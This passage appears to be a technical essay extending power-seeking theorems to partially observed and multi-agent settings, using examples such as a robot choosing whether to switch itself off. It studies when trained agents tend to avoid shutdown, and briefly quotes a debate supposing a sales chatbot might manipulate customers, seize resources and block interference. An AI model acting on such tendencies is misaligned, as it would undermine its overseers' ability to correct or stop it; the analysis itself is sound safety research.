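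The following table gives probabilities of death for the original three-ending Pac-Man with utilities of 10, 5 and 0. Each column covers two arrangements, since the fruits can swap values.

| Decision rule | Ghost worth 10 | Ghost worth 5 | Ghost worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best option | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst option | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Boltzmann, T = 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |
| Best of two random draws | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
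| Satisficer, threshold 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Quantilizer, top half | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |

Each rule gives death a probability above one half in at most one column, and the satisficer never does. The satisficer gives survival a probability above one half when the ghost is worth 0 and is otherwise indifferent between death and survival.

Each row adds up to 1, apart from rounding, so every rule leads to death one time in three on average over the six arrangements, the same rate as picking an ending at random. The tendency to survive therefore comes from there being two fruits and only one ghost, not from how well the agent pursues its goal.

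Every random choice in the proposition is a choice among lotteries, and the agent then carries out the chosen lottery. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving a car to a randomly chosen destination, as opposed to turning the steering wheel at random. An agent that chooses its actions at random may never reach most of the lotteries in C.

The result for quantilizers also assumes that every lottery in C starts with equal weight. A designer might instead give more weight to familiar or apparently safe options. For unequal weights, Turner and Tadepalli only conjecture that the tendency holds, and only if every option in B has at least as much weight as every option in A.

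### Rules that depend only on expected utility

Theorem A.13 covers the rules that Turner and Tadepalli call EU-determined. Under such a rule, the probability of choosing from a set depends only on how many options that set and C contain, and on the expected utilities of those options. If B contains n copies of A, and each involution maps C onto itself, every EU-determined rule has the n-to-1 tendency.

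The proof takes three steps. First, permuting the outcomes in all the lotteries and in the utility function leaves every dot product unchanged, so the probabilities don't change either. Second, the permutation maps C onto itself, so the decision-maker faces the same choice set. The copy Bᵢ is therefore exactly as likely under φᵢu as A was under u. Third, B includes Bᵢ, so choosing from B is at least as likely as choosing from Bᵢ. The counting then proceeds as before.

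A rule falls outside this class if it treats an option differently because of its label, even if only to break ties. Suppose an agent maximizes expected utility but chooses the ghost whenever the ghost is among the best options. With utilities of 10, 10 and 0, it chooses the ghost in two of the three arrangements, although every choice it makes is optimal.

Trained systems can have defaults of this kind. If the reward is zero everywhere, a learning algorithm gets no signal to change its initial policy, and permuting the zeros changes nothing. Turner and Tadepalli therefore exclude the all-zero reward function from their analysis of trained agents. For a team, the corresponding difficulty arises when the joint policy results from something other than comparing joint expected utilities.

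### Training algorithms

Proposition A.11 assumes a known list of lotteries, but a training algorithm has to discover what is possible. Turner and Tadepalli treat the whole training process as the decision-maker. It takes a reward function as its parameter and produces a policy, possibly at random.

One result covers a simple learner with five actions, each of which has a fixed reward. Over 100 trials, the learner mostly repeats the action that has looked best so far, but explores a fraction ε of the time. If one action is strictly best, the learner settles on it with probability at least 1 − (1 − ε/4)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.92 for ε = 0.1. The learner is 4-retargetable from the first action to the other four.

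Their larger example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. They ask whether an agent will have left the first room after 1,000 steps if its reward depends only on the items it holds at that point. An agent that stays can end up with a key or nothing, while one that leaves can end up with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. Swapping the key's reward with each of the other three gives n = 3. Therefore, if all four rewards are positive, a reward-maximizing agent is at least as likely to leave as to stay for at least three-quarters of the arrangements.

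A training algorithm has this tendency only if it can find the other rooms. Turner and Tadepalli infer from published scores that DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never leaves the first room, so no choice of reward could retarget it. They expect algorithms that explore better to be more retargetable, and speculate that algorithms generally become more retargetable as they become more capable. This part of their argument is semi-formal and relies on reasoning about the game, not on training runs.

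The tendency also depends on what the rewards are attached to. The player has five possible first moves, and Turner and Tadepalli suppose that all of them except climbing down the ladder are fatal. If each first move has its own reward, and no two rewards are equal, four-fifths of the arrangements favour one of the fatal moves. If the rewards are attached to the screen that the player sees at the end, most arrangements favour climbing down, because a dead player cannot reach most of those screens.

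### Flipping pixels

Turner's pixel-flipping example separates these cases more cleanly. An agent watches a black-and-white screen and chooses one pixel to flip at each step. If it flips pixel 1 on its first move, it "dies", meaning that it can still choose pixels but its choices no longer affect the screen. With a four-pixel screen and a four-step episode, we can compare flipping pixel 1 first with flipping pixel 2 first.

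Utility can be defined over observation histories, so that each sequence of four screens can have any utility. Flipping pixel 1 leads to a single history, the death history. After flipping pixel 2, the agent has three free choices among four pixels, and each combination produces a different history, giving 4³ = 64 histories. The environment is deterministic, so the agent can reach each history with certainty, and swapping the death history with any of the 64 maps the choice set onto itself. This gives n = 64 and a share of at least 64/65.

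The tendency grows quickly with the length of the episode and the size of the screen. In a 50-step episode, there are 4⁴⁹ histories after flipping pixel 2, or about 3 × 10²⁹. With a screen of 100 by 100 pixels, there are 10,000⁴⁹, or 10¹⁹⁶.

Rewards in an MDP allow less variety, because they belong to individual states and add up over time. If the agent remains forever in its final state, which consists of the last screen and whether the agent is alive, and maximizes average reward, then only the final state matters. Death leads to one final state, and flipping pixel 2 leads to eight, so n = 8. (Each flip changes the number of black pixels by one, so only patterns with an even number can appear after four flips from a blank screen. Turner counts all 16 patterns of four pixels.) The share is 8/9, and lengthening the episode to 50 steps doesn't change it.

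Utility can also range over action-observation histories, which list the agent's choices along with the screens. A dead agent still makes three more choices. They don't affect the screen, but each of the 64 possible combinations counts as a different outcome. Both sides therefore have 64 outcomes, and an involution that pairs them off works equally well in both directions, so every orbit contains as many utility functions that favour pixel 1 as favour pixel 2. Turner says optimal behaviour for such utilities looks like random twitching.

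| Utility defined over | Outcomes after pixel 1 | Outcomes after pixel 2 | Guaranteed share for pixel 2, 4 steps | Guaranteed share for pixel 2, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation histories | 1 | 64 | 98.5% | All but about 3 in 10³⁰ |
| Final states | 1 | 8 | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| Action-observation histories | 64 | 64 | 50% | 50% |

(The outcome counts are for four steps.)

The environment and the agent's abilities are the same in all three rows. Only the list of outcomes that can have different utilities has changed.

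In a random environment, a more detailed list of outcomes can also prevent the theorem from applying. Suppose flipping pixel 1 first lights one of three lamps at random, and flipping pixel 2 first lights one of two others. If the observations include the lamps, every lottery available after flipping pixel 1 is spread evenly over three histories, and every lottery available after flipping pixel 2 is spread evenly over two. No permutation of the histories can turn one kind of lottery into the other. If utility ignores the lamps, the original counts apply again.

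### A team that logs its actions

A designer can turn observation histories into action-observation histories by including the agent's last action in its next observation. Turner and Tadepalli do not discuss teams, but the counting in their results suggests that logging actions this way can weaken a team's tendency to keep its options open.

Suppose two robots operate the four-pixel screen together. One chooses the row of the pixel to flip and the other chooses the column. The screen responds predictably, so the robots can agree on any sequence of flips in advance and do just as well without a radio. If utility ranges over the sequence of screens, the counts are the same as for one agent, with 1 history after flipping pixel 1 and 64 after flipping pixel 2.

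If the observations include a log of the row robot's choices, there are 2³ = 8 different histories after "death", because that robot can still choose between two rows at each of the three remaining steps. There are still 64 after flipping pixel 2, because the screens already revealed which rows the robot chose. The ratio falls from 64:1 to 8:1, and the guaranteed share from 98.5% to 88.9%. If the log also includes the column robot's choices, both sides have 64 histories and the tendency disappears.

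A partial log may still leave a very strong tendency in a long episode. Over 50 steps, logging only the row robot leaves a ratio of 2⁴⁹ to 1, or about 6 × 10¹⁴ to 1.

Logged messages have the same effect if the screen would have shown their content anyway, for example because each message is an order that determines the next flip, but idle messages do not. If the robots can exchange one bit at each of the last three steps, whether or not the screen still responds, logging those bits multiplies the number of histories by eight on both sides, from 1 and 64 to 8 and 512, so the ratio stays the same.

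The tendency also doesn't weaken in this example if the reward depends on the current state and joint action, as it usually does in a Dec-POMDP. For robots that maximize average reward, death leads to one final state with four possible joint actions, and flipping pixel 2 leads to eight final states with four joint actions each. That is 4 outcomes against 32, still a ratio of 8 to 1. But if the state itself contains a complete log of past actions, both sides have the same number of outcomes again.

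## What changes when one agent sees only part of the state

The original theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state and has sole control over the actions. A single agent in a POMDP can't see the full state, but it still receives every observation and chooses every action. The members of a team lack both the full view and sole control.

With finitely many actions, observations and steps, the agent has finitely many deterministic policies, and each produces one lottery over outcomes. The swap argument requires only a finite set of lotteries, so it applies to POMDPs unchanged. But hidden information affects which lotteries are in the set, which can reverse a tendency to stay active.

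### A workshop with hidden wiring

Suppose a robot in a hall can either switch itself off for good or enter a workshop and pull a lever once, up or down. One direction starts a machine that makes pots forever, and the other starts a machine that makes plates forever. A coin toss has already determined which direction starts which machine. The robot maximizes average reward, so only three outcomes matter: off, pots and plates.

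A robot that sees the wiring can choose any of the three with certainty. One that knows nothing about the wiring gets pots or plates with equal probability whichever way it pulls. A robot whose wiring diagram is correct 80% of the time can get the product it prefers with probability 0.8.

The table shows the best expected reward in the workshop when the outcomes are worth 10, 6 and 0 in some order. Each of the three middle columns covers two arrangements, since pots and plates can swap values.

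| What the robot knows about the wiring | Off worth 10 | Off worth 6 | Off worth 0 | Arrangements that favour the workshop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 6 | 10 | 10 | 4 of 6 |
| An 80% reliable diagram | 4.8 | 8 | 9.2 | 4 of 6 |
| Nothing | 3 | 5 | 8 | 2 of 6 |

For the robot that knows nothing, most arrangements favour switching off. This depends on the rewards, because replacing the 6 with a 4 makes the workshop better in four of the six arrangements. Having the diagram doesn't guarantee that most arrangements favour the workshop. If the middle reward is 9, the robot with the diagram expects only 8 from the workshop when off is worth 9, so four of the six arrangements favour switching off.

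The proof fails because no permutation of the outcomes turns a guaranteed outcome into an even chance of two others. The workshop therefore contains no copy of being off unless the robot can learn the wiring. Turner and colleagues warn that irregular randomness in an environment can make their similarity requirement hard to satisfy. Hidden information has the same effect even in a regular environment, because an agent that can't tell two states apart has to accept a mixture of their consequences. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to extend to partial observation, but this holds only with extra conditions on what the agent can find out.

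### Why the best policy needs memory

Now suppose the diagram hangs in the hall, and the workshop looks the same however it is wired. A policy that depends only on the current observation has to pull the lever the same way every time, so it produces pots half the time. A robot that remembers the diagram can produce them 80% of the time.

The original proof needed only policies that map states to actions, but for a POMDP the list of lotteries has to include those produced by policies that use the whole history. In the workshop, a robot that reads the diagram has four plans. Always pulling up and always pulling down each produce pots with probability 0.5. Using the diagram to aim for pots raises that probability to 0.8, and using it to aim for plates lowers it to 0.2.

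With an infinite horizon, there are infinitely many histories and policies, and possibly infinitely many lotteries. Turner has said that it is then unclear how to define the non-dominated lotteries, and that some of his key results no longer hold. He also suggested that finite sets may be enough in practice, because a finite mind can only plan over a finite horizon and consider finitely many outcomes.

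An earlier follow-up post, *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems*, covers the case where the next state depends on the last n states. We can treat each block of n states as a single state and recover an ordinary MDP. The post still assumes full observation. Using blocks of recent observations doesn't solve partial observability in general, since the robot may have read the diagram any number of steps ago.

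### Treating the history as the state

An agent with perfect memory always knows its own history. We can therefore build a new MDP whose states are complete histories of observations and actions. The agent sees its state in this MDP, and the probabilities of the next history depend only on the current history and the chosen action. An optimal policy for the new MDP is also optimal for the original POMDP.

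This works for planning, but if every history can have its own reward and the histories branch evenly, permuting the rewards favours no action over another, as in the pixel-flipping example with logged actions. POWER also changes. Suppose a switched-off robot still issues two more binary commands, which have no effect but are recorded in its history. It then has four possible final histories, as does an active robot that issues two commands, if we ignore what the active robot observes. If the rewards for the final histories are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, both robots have POWER of 4/5, the expected maximum of four draws. If the commands weren't recorded, the switched-off robot would have only one possible final history and POWER of 1/2.

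Turner and a commenter called Ofer argued about this construction under one of Turner's posts on MDP models. Ofer pointed out that adding a log of past actions to the state "unrolls" any MDP into an evenly branching tree. With independent, identically distributed rewards, POWER is then the same everywhere. But the log is a tiny part of the environment and affects nothing else, so Ofer thought it was absurd for instrumental convergence to disappear when the log is added.

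Turner accepted the calculation but replied that the original reward functions still exist in the unrolled environment, as a special class that ignores the log. If we consider only those, the agent has the same tendencies as before. If we consider every possible reward function on the unrolled states, nearly all depend on the log, and most no longer favour any particular kind of action.

Ofer objected that the log is not special, since a security camera's recording is also part of the state and could reveal the agent's past actions. Turner answered that a camera would record nothing about the choices of an agent that had been destroyed, whereas the hypothetical log would continue to list them. Ofer replied that in a deterministic, time-reversible environment, the present state generally reveals the complete action history unless different actions have the same effect.

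Partial observation weakens this last argument. Turner has noted elsewhere that reversibility is not enough to remove instrumental convergence when the agent does not see the full state. Traces of old actions may survive in the world without reaching the agent's sensors, and a utility function over observations assigns the same utility whether or not those traces exist.

They also discussed a sales chatbot. If its state is the text of the conversation, including messages it sends after the customer has closed the browser, every state again has the same POWER. Turner saw no instrumentally convergent goals in this model. Ofer thought that a sufficiently capable chatbot might still manipulate the customer, seize resources and prevent interference in order to increase its sales. Turner answered that this described what one reward function might favour, while instrumental convergence concerns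 what most reward functions favour.

Ofer suggested giving more weight to simple reward functions, since designers are more likely to use them. Turner agreed that POWER can be calculated with such weights, but doubted that they would necessarily restore the tendency, because many simple reward functions also refer to past actions. Their disagreement is mostly about which goals to count. In a standard POMDP, rewards depend on the underlying states (and perhaps the current action), which excludes most reward functions over histories, while giving every history its own reward includes them.

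Histories also complicate other theorems about general agents. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav, 2026) extends a 2025 result that an agent able to achieve a rich enough range of goals must contain a model of its environment. The method probes the agent repeatedly from the same history, but a history never recurs within an episode because it only grows. Goyal and Yadav therefore assume that the environment can be reset. Approximate resets, to a belief close to the target, add only a small, bounded error.

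### Treating the belief as the state

Since a single agent can do as well with its belief as with its full history, we can also use beliefs as states. This again gives a fully observed model, known as the belief MDP. After each action and observation, Bayes' rule gives the next belief. Different histories that lead to the same belief become a single state, so a log of ineffective commands no longer creates extra outcomes. (Planners for teams use a different summary, the occupancy state, which is a joint distribution over states and all agents' histories.)

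Even if there are only two underlying states, there are infinitely many beliefs, one for every probability between 0 and 1. This is not a serious obstacle, because a finite horizon and a fixed starting belief leave only finitely many beliefs that the agent can reach. More importantly, the reward function still contains only one number per underlying state. The reward for a belief is the average

r(b) = b₁r₁ + b₂r₂ + … + bₘrₘ,

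where bᵢ is the probability of state i and rᵢ is its reward. If pots are worth 10 and plates are worth 0, an even chance of either is worth 5.

We therefore can't rearrange rewards among beliefs as if they were independent states. Suppose we swapped the reward of "certainly pots" with that of "pots or plates with equal probability". The even chance would be worth 10, while certain pots would be worth 5 and certain plates 0. No rewards for pots and plates can produce these values, because the even chance has to be worth the average of certain pots and certain plates, which is 2.5.

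The proof can use only permutations that rearrange the rewards of the underlying states. Permuting beliefs as if they were states leads to a false theorem. For example, the robot that knows nothing about the wiring chooses between the belief "off" and the belief "pots or plates with equal probability". If these were two ordinary states, swapping them would show that at least as many reward functions favour the workshop as favour switching off. But if the three underlying states have rewards of 10, 6 and 0 in some order, four of the six possible orders favour switching off.

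Visit distributions over beliefs also reduce to distributions over the underlying states. After the robot reads its 80% reliable diagram, its probability that pulling up makes pots is either 0.8 or 0.2, with equal chances, and these average to the original 0.5. In the same way, averaging the beliefs that the agent might hold at any later step gives the actual probabilities of the states at that step. Adding these up with discounting gives a vector f with one entry per underlying state, so the policy's value is again f · r.

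### A nine-state example

An unsigned, unpublished working note uses this reduction to give an example of power-seeking in a POMDP. The model has nine states, consisting of a start state, two intermediate states s₁ and s₂, and six terminal states x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, x₃ and y₃. There are two actions, left and right, and only one possible observation, so the agent learns nothing about the state from observing it. Each action therefore takes a given belief to exactly one next belief, even when the move between states is random.

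The note then applies Theorem A.13, the result for rules that depend only on expected utility. The theorem applies because an optimal agent in the belief MDP compares dot products between the reward function and mixtures of the underlying states. The rest of the argument does not use the infinite belief space.

To see how the counting could work, suppose that going left from the start leads to s₁ and going right leads to s₂. From s₁, left leads to x₁ with probability 0.7 and y₁ with probability 0.3, and right leads to x₂ with probability 0.7 and y₂ with probability 0.3. From s₂, both actions lead to x₃ with probability 0.7 and y₃ with probability 0.3.

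An agent that maximizes average reward can choose among three lotteries, two after going left and one after going right. Swapping x₃ with x₁ and y₃ with y₁ exchanges the right-hand lottery with the first left-hand lottery and leaves the second unchanged. Swapping x₃ with x₂ and y₃ with y₂ instead exchanges the right-hand lottery with the second and leaves the first unchanged. The left side therefore contains two copies of the right, so in each orbit at least twice as many reward functions favour going left as favour going right.

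Discounting weakens this guarantee because visits to s₁ and s₂ then count. Any involution that matches the two sides must swap s₁ with s₂, which turns the unmatched left-hand plan into one that passes through s₂ and ends in x₁ and y₁ or x₂ and y₂. No such plan exists, so Theorem A.13 no longer applies. The swap argument for optimal choice still works when the larger side has extra options, but it guarantees only a ratio of 1:1.

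An agent that saw every state would have the same lotteries with these transitions, because they are random only on the way to a terminal state, when no useful decisions remain. The example is therefore a good check that the theorem works with beliefs, but it does not show what an agent loses when it cannot see the full state. The note also allows only one observation, so it leaves out agents that can gather information.

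### POWER when the agent cannot see where it is

Averaging POWER over the possible next states scores an action too highly if the agent can't tell those states apart. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1 and the robot is far-sighted, both wirings of the workshop give a POWER of 2/3, so entering the workshop scores 2/3. But a robot that can't see the wiring only gets the average of the rewards for pots and plates, which has an expected value of 1/2, no better than being off.

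The difference lies in the order of two operations. An agent that sees the next state can re-optimize after each transition, so we find the maximum for each state and then take the average. Otherwise, we take the average for each policy first and then find the maximum. We can define the POWER of a belief b accordingly:

POWER(b, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[max over π of Σ b(s)(V(π, s) − R(s))]

Here the sum runs over states s, V(π, s) is the value of policy π if the true state is s, and E averages over reward functions. The policy π may use everything the agent observes later, but it can't depend directly on s.

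Moving the maximum outside the average cannot raise the result, because no single policy does better in any state than the policy that is best for that state. Partial information gives a value in between. For each signal the agent might receive, we find the policy with the highest average value over the states that remain possible, and then we average these values over the signals. With the 80% reliable diagram, the robot gets the better product with probability 0.8 and the worse one with probability 0.2, for an expected reward of 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6.

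The MDP definition of POWER can even rank two actions in the wrong order when the agent sees only part of the state. Suppose a robot can go through one of two doors. The first leads to a room where it can choose either of two products. The second leads to a room with three buttons and three products, where each button is equally likely to make any of the three. A robot that sees how the buttons are wired has a POWER of 2/3 in the first room and 3/4 in the second. If it can't see the wiring, its POWER in the second room is only 1/2, so the first door leads to more POWER.

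With this definition, the swap argument also works for beliefs. If the future visit distributions available from b contain a copy of those available from another belief, b has at least as much POWER for most distributions over reward functions. Comparing two actions works the same way, because one history-based policy can include a different plan for every observation that might follow. The set of all such policies gives one list of lotteries for each action, which repairs the step that failed when the agent could not see its next state.

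The variant of POWER that Turner and colleagues define for limited agents covers this case only partly, because its policies map states to actions. It could describe a robot that always pulls the lever up because both wirings look alike, but not one that remembers a diagram from the hall.

Under the maximum occupancy principle, a related theory, agents act to occupy as many future paths of actions and states as possible, without any external reward. The original version assumed full observation, so it needed a similar change. *Extending the Maximal Occupancy Principle in partially observable scenarios* (2026) adds equations for updating beliefs about hidden variables, reformulates the value function that guides the agent's choices, and demonstrates the resulting behaviour in grid worlds.

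### Finding out as a way of keeping options open

Reading the diagram enlarges the set of lotteries the robot can bring about, even though the workshop itself stays the same. Without the diagram, the robot can produce only an even chance of pots or plates. After reading it, the robot can also get pots with probability 0.8 or plates with probability 0.8, and it can still produce the even chance by ignoring the diagram.

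If inspecting the diagram carries no penalty and the outcomes don't include whether the robot inspected it, the option to inspect can't reduce the robot's best expected reward under any reward function. This is stronger than a majority result and requires no permutations, because the original set of lotteries is a subset of the new one. If the diagram is always correct, inspection also restores the tendency to stay active, because the robot can then choose pots or plates with certainty. The workshop is therefore better than switching off in four of the six arrangements of any three different rewards.

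More information does not always mean more options. A second, independent diagram that is also 80% reliable gives the robot no new lotteries. When the two diagrams agree, the robot can follow them, but when they disagree, it has only an even chance of getting its preferred product. Its overall probability of getting that product is therefore 0.64 + 0.32/2 = 0.8, as before. With a third such diagram, the robot could follow the majority and raise this probability to 0.896.

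The result also changes if inspection alters the state. Suppose the robot has to break a seal to read a perfectly reliable diagram, and rewards can depend on whether the seal is intact. The workshop now has four possible outcomes: pots or plates, each with an intact or a broken seal. A robot that leaves the seal intact has an even chance of getting pots or plates, while one that breaks it can choose between the two outcomes with a broken seal.

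Some reward functions now favour leaving the seal intact, such as one that gives high rewards to both outcomes with an intact seal. But an agent that breaks the seal and ignores the diagram faces a copy of the even chance it had with the seal intact, so the swap argument for optimal choice applies to these two options. Therefore, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour breaking the seal as favour leaving it intact. When the rewards are 10, 6, 4 and 0, breaking the seal is better in 16 of the 24 arrangements and leaving it intact is better in the other 8.

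This copy matches exactly only if inspection has no other effect on what follows. If inspection destroys the robot one time in a hundred, the robot can no longer reproduce the even chance of pots or plates. With discounting, a delay would also break the match.

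## Which outcomes a team can reach from local observations

A team's reachable set is the set of outcome lotteries that its joint policies can bring about. This set depends on which member observes what, as well as on how much the members observe in total, because one member may have information that another needs and no way to pass it on. A single agent, by contrast, can act on everything its sensors record.

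### Counting joint policies

With a finite horizon, we can in principle list every deterministic joint policy and calculate its lottery. Suppose an agent has |A| actions and receives one of |O| observations after each step, where |O| is at least 2. Over h steps it can face 1 + |O| + … + |O|^(h−1) observation histories, and its policy has to name an action for each. According to Oliehoek and colleagues, the agent therefore has

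|A|^((|O|^h − 1)/(|O| − 1))

deterministic policies. Multiplying the agents' numbers together gives the number of joint policies. In the two-agent tiger problem, each agent has three actions and two possible observations:

| Steps | Observation histories per agent | Policies per agent | Joint policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 27 | 729 |
| 3 | 7 | 2,187 | 4.8 million |
| 4 | 15 | 14.3 million | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ |

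Each extra step squares the number of joint policies and multiplies the result by nine.

The formula leaves out the agent's own actions, although they are part of its local history, because an agent with a deterministic policy can work out its past actions from its observations. Over three steps an agent has 43 histories of actions and observations, which would give about 3 × 10²⁰ policies, but these produce only the same behaviours as the 2,187 policies based on observations alone. An agent that randomizes does need a record of its actions.

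Different joint policies can also have the same consequences. In the table-moving example, each robot looks once at its camera and then pushes. It can follow the camera, do the opposite, always push left or always push right, so the two robots have 16 joint policies. These produce only seven different lotteries:

| Joint policy | Number of joint policies | Through the door | Hits the shut door | Jams |
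|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both follow their cameras | 1 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Both do the opposite | 1 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| One follows, the other does the opposite | 2 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| Both always push the same way | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| They always push different ways | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One follows, the other always pushes one way | 4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| One does the opposite, the other always pushes one way | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

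The only outcome the robots can guarantee is a jam.

A team with an infinite horizon has infinitely many joint policies. When rewards are discounted, *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (Peralez, Delage and colleagues, 2024) cuts the horizon at a point where the remaining rewards hardly matter. If γ = 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, a team that plans only for the first 66 steps loses at most 0.01 of its discounted total. A finite set of lotteries is then enough for most purposes, although the error could still reverse the ranking of two first moves with nearly equal values.

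### One action for every situation that looks the same

When robot 1's camera indicates the left door, robot 2's camera may indicate either door. Robot 1 can't push left in one case and right in the other, because its local history is the same in both. Each private history belongs to several joint histories, and Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues (2016) identify this overlap as what sets Dec-POMDPs apart from centralized problems in *Optimally Solving Dec-POMDPs as Continuous-State MDPs*.

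The restriction leaves the robots only 16 of the 256 plans they could follow with a radio. With a radio, they could base their actions on both cameras. The pair of cameras has four possible readings, and a plan could assign any of the four joint actions to each reading, giving 4⁴ = 256 plans. The other 240 plans each make at least one robot's push depend on a camera it can't see. One of these is "Follow the cameras if they agree, otherwise both push left", which produces the lottery (0.8, 0.2, 0).

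Every plan available without the radio remains available with it. As Lauri and Oliehoek (2020) point out in *Multi-agent active perception with prediction rewards*, the best decentralized strategy is therefore at most as good as the best centralized one. How much the radio helps depends on the reward function. With rewards of (10, 0, −10) for the three outcomes, it raises the best expected reward from 5.0 to 8.0. With (10, −10, 0), the best expected reward is 6.0 with or without the radio, because when the cameras disagree, a jam is no worse on average than pushing together.

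### Why an agent's belief is not enough

A single agent in a POMDP can replace its history with a belief about the state, but a team member's best action also depends on its teammates' policies. Suppose the rewards are (10, 0, −10) and robot 1's camera indicates the right door, so robot 1 believes that door is open with probability 0.8. If robot 2 always pushes left, robot 1 should push left too, for an expected reward of 2, since pushing right would certainly jam the table. If robot 2 instead follows its own camera, robot 1 should push right with the same belief, for an expected reward of 3.2, compared with −5.2 for pushing left.

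Robot 1 therefore has to consider what robot 2 may have observed and how robot 2 would respond. This is manageable if the planner has already fixed robot 2's policy. Oliehoek and colleagues describe this problem as a POMDP whose state includes the other agents' observation histories, so robot 1 can hold a belief over this larger state. But a planner that has to choose both policies together can't take either as given. In 2013, Oliehoek wrote in *Sufficient Plan-Time Statistics for Decentralized POMDPs* that nobody yet knew whether a more compact summary could replace an agent's local history without fixing the other agents' policies.

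In a team, an agent's belief about the state can depend on its teammates' policies. Zhang, Miehling and Başar (2019) attribute this to a lack of perfect recall in *Online Planning for Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, meaning that no agent knows all the team's past observations and actions. An agent acting alone remembers its own actions, so it can update its belief without knowing the policy that chose them. A team member has to infer some of its teammates' actions from their policies.

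For example, suppose robot 1's camera indicates left, robot 1 pushes left, and the table jams, so robot 2 must have pushed right. If robot 2 follows its camera, then its camera indicated right, which cancels robot 1's reading, and robot 1's probability for the left door falls from 0.8 to 0.5. If robot 2 always pushes right, the jam gives no information about the doors, and the probability stays at 0.8.

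Some teams avoid these difficulties. *Scaling Up Decentralized MDPs Through Heuristic Search* (Dibangoye, Amato and Doniec, 2012) studies two agents that try to meet on a grid. Each sees only its own position, and neither affects how the other moves. Their positions together give the full state. An agent's past positions therefore contain no information about its teammate, so an optimal policy can depend only on the agent's current position and the time step.

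### What the planner can track

The planner sees none of the observations during execution, but it knows the model and has chosen the joint policy. It can therefore calculate how likely each combination of state and joint history is at every step. This probability distribution is the occupancy state. For the table-moving robots, after they have looked at their cameras but before they push, it is:

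| Open door | Both indicate left | Robot 1 left, robot 2 right | Robot 1 right, robot 2 left | Both indicate right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Right | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

Rescaling a column to add up to 1 gives the belief of someone who can see both cameras. In the first column, the left door is open with probability 0.32/0.34, about 0.94. *Information Gathering in Decentralized POMDPs by Policy Graph Improvement* (Lauri, Pajarinen and Peters, 2019) uses such joint beliefs to plan for teams that collect data, but each agent in its model acts only on its own past. Robot 1 can tell the first two columns from the last two, but can't tell the columns within each pair apart.

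At each step the planner picks a joint decision rule d, which consists of one rule per agent for turning its local history into an action. If σ(s, H) is the probability of state s and joint history H, the next occupancy state is

σ′(s′, H′) = Σ σ(s, H) × P(s′, o | s, d(H)),

where the sum runs over states s, and H′ is the history H followed by the joint action d(H) and the joint observation o. The environment may be random, but this update is not: the same occupancy state and the same decision rule always lead to the same next occupancy state. Peralez and colleagues accordingly treat planning as an MDP with deterministic transitions, whose states are occupancy states and whose actions are joint decision rules.

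The reward for a decision rule is an average over the entries of the occupancy state. As with beliefs, we can permute the rewards of the underlying outcomes, but we can't assign rewards to occupancy states independently.

Peralez and colleagues also show that the planner can choose the agents' rules one after another without loss. When it chooses robot 2's rule, it knows robot 1's rule but not what robot 1's camera will show, so the order of planning gives neither robot extra information.

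Different past joint policies can lead to the same occupancy state. Oliehoek counted how often this happens in standard test problems, using distributions over states and observation histories. In the tiger problem, the nine joint actions at the first step lead to only two distributions. One results when both agents listen and learn something about the tiger. The other results when either agent opens a door, because the tiger then moves to a random side and they learn nothing from the sounds they hear. After two steps, 729 past joint policies lead to 20 distributions, and after three steps, 4.8 million lead to 4,520. In a firefighting problem, all 729 two-step policies lead to different distributions.

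### Information the agents have in common

An occupancy state covers teams that share nothing during execution. Other teams share some of their observations, perhaps after a delay. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) analyses such teams by imagining a coordinator who knows only what every agent knows. At each step the coordinator gives each agent a prescription, a rule for turning the agent's private information into an action. Nayyar and colleagues prove that every strategy of the original team corresponds to a strategy of the coordinator with the same expected cost, and vice versa.

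The coordinator's calculations use only common information, so every agent can do them separately and arrive at the same prescriptions. The team therefore does not need an actual coordinator.

In their simplest example, two agents each see a common signal and a private signal, then choose an action. Every signal and action is binary. Each agent can face four combinations of signals, so it has 2⁴ = 16 strategies, and the team has 16 × 16 = 256. The coordinator can treat the two values of the common signal separately. For each value, an agent has four possible prescriptions, so the coordinator compares 4 × 4 = 16 pairs, or 32 across both values.

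The coordinator is a single decision-maker in a POMDP. Its belief is a distribution over the state and the agents' private information, given the information they share. If all the agents receive only the same observations, this is an ordinary belief about the state. If they share no information, it becomes an occupancy state, as Zhang and colleagues note. Delayed communication is an intermediate case, in which observations reach the other agents k steps late. The coordinator in Oliehoek's version then only has to track each agent's last k private observations, because everyone already knows the earlier ones.

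Common information can be worth more than a larger amount of private information. If both robots could see a single camera that is right 80% of the time, they could follow it together and achieve (0.8, 0.2, 0). With rewards of (10, 0, −10), that gives 8.0, whereas two private cameras of the same quality give only 5.0.

### POWER without a visible state

POWER averages a state's optimal value over reward functions, but for a team, a state may not have a definite value even under a single reward function.

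With rewards of (10, 0, −10), "always push left" and "always push right" are both optimal joint policies for the robots with private cameras, each with an expected reward of 5.0. If the left door is open, the first policy yields 10 and the second yields 0, so the optimal value from that state could be either number.

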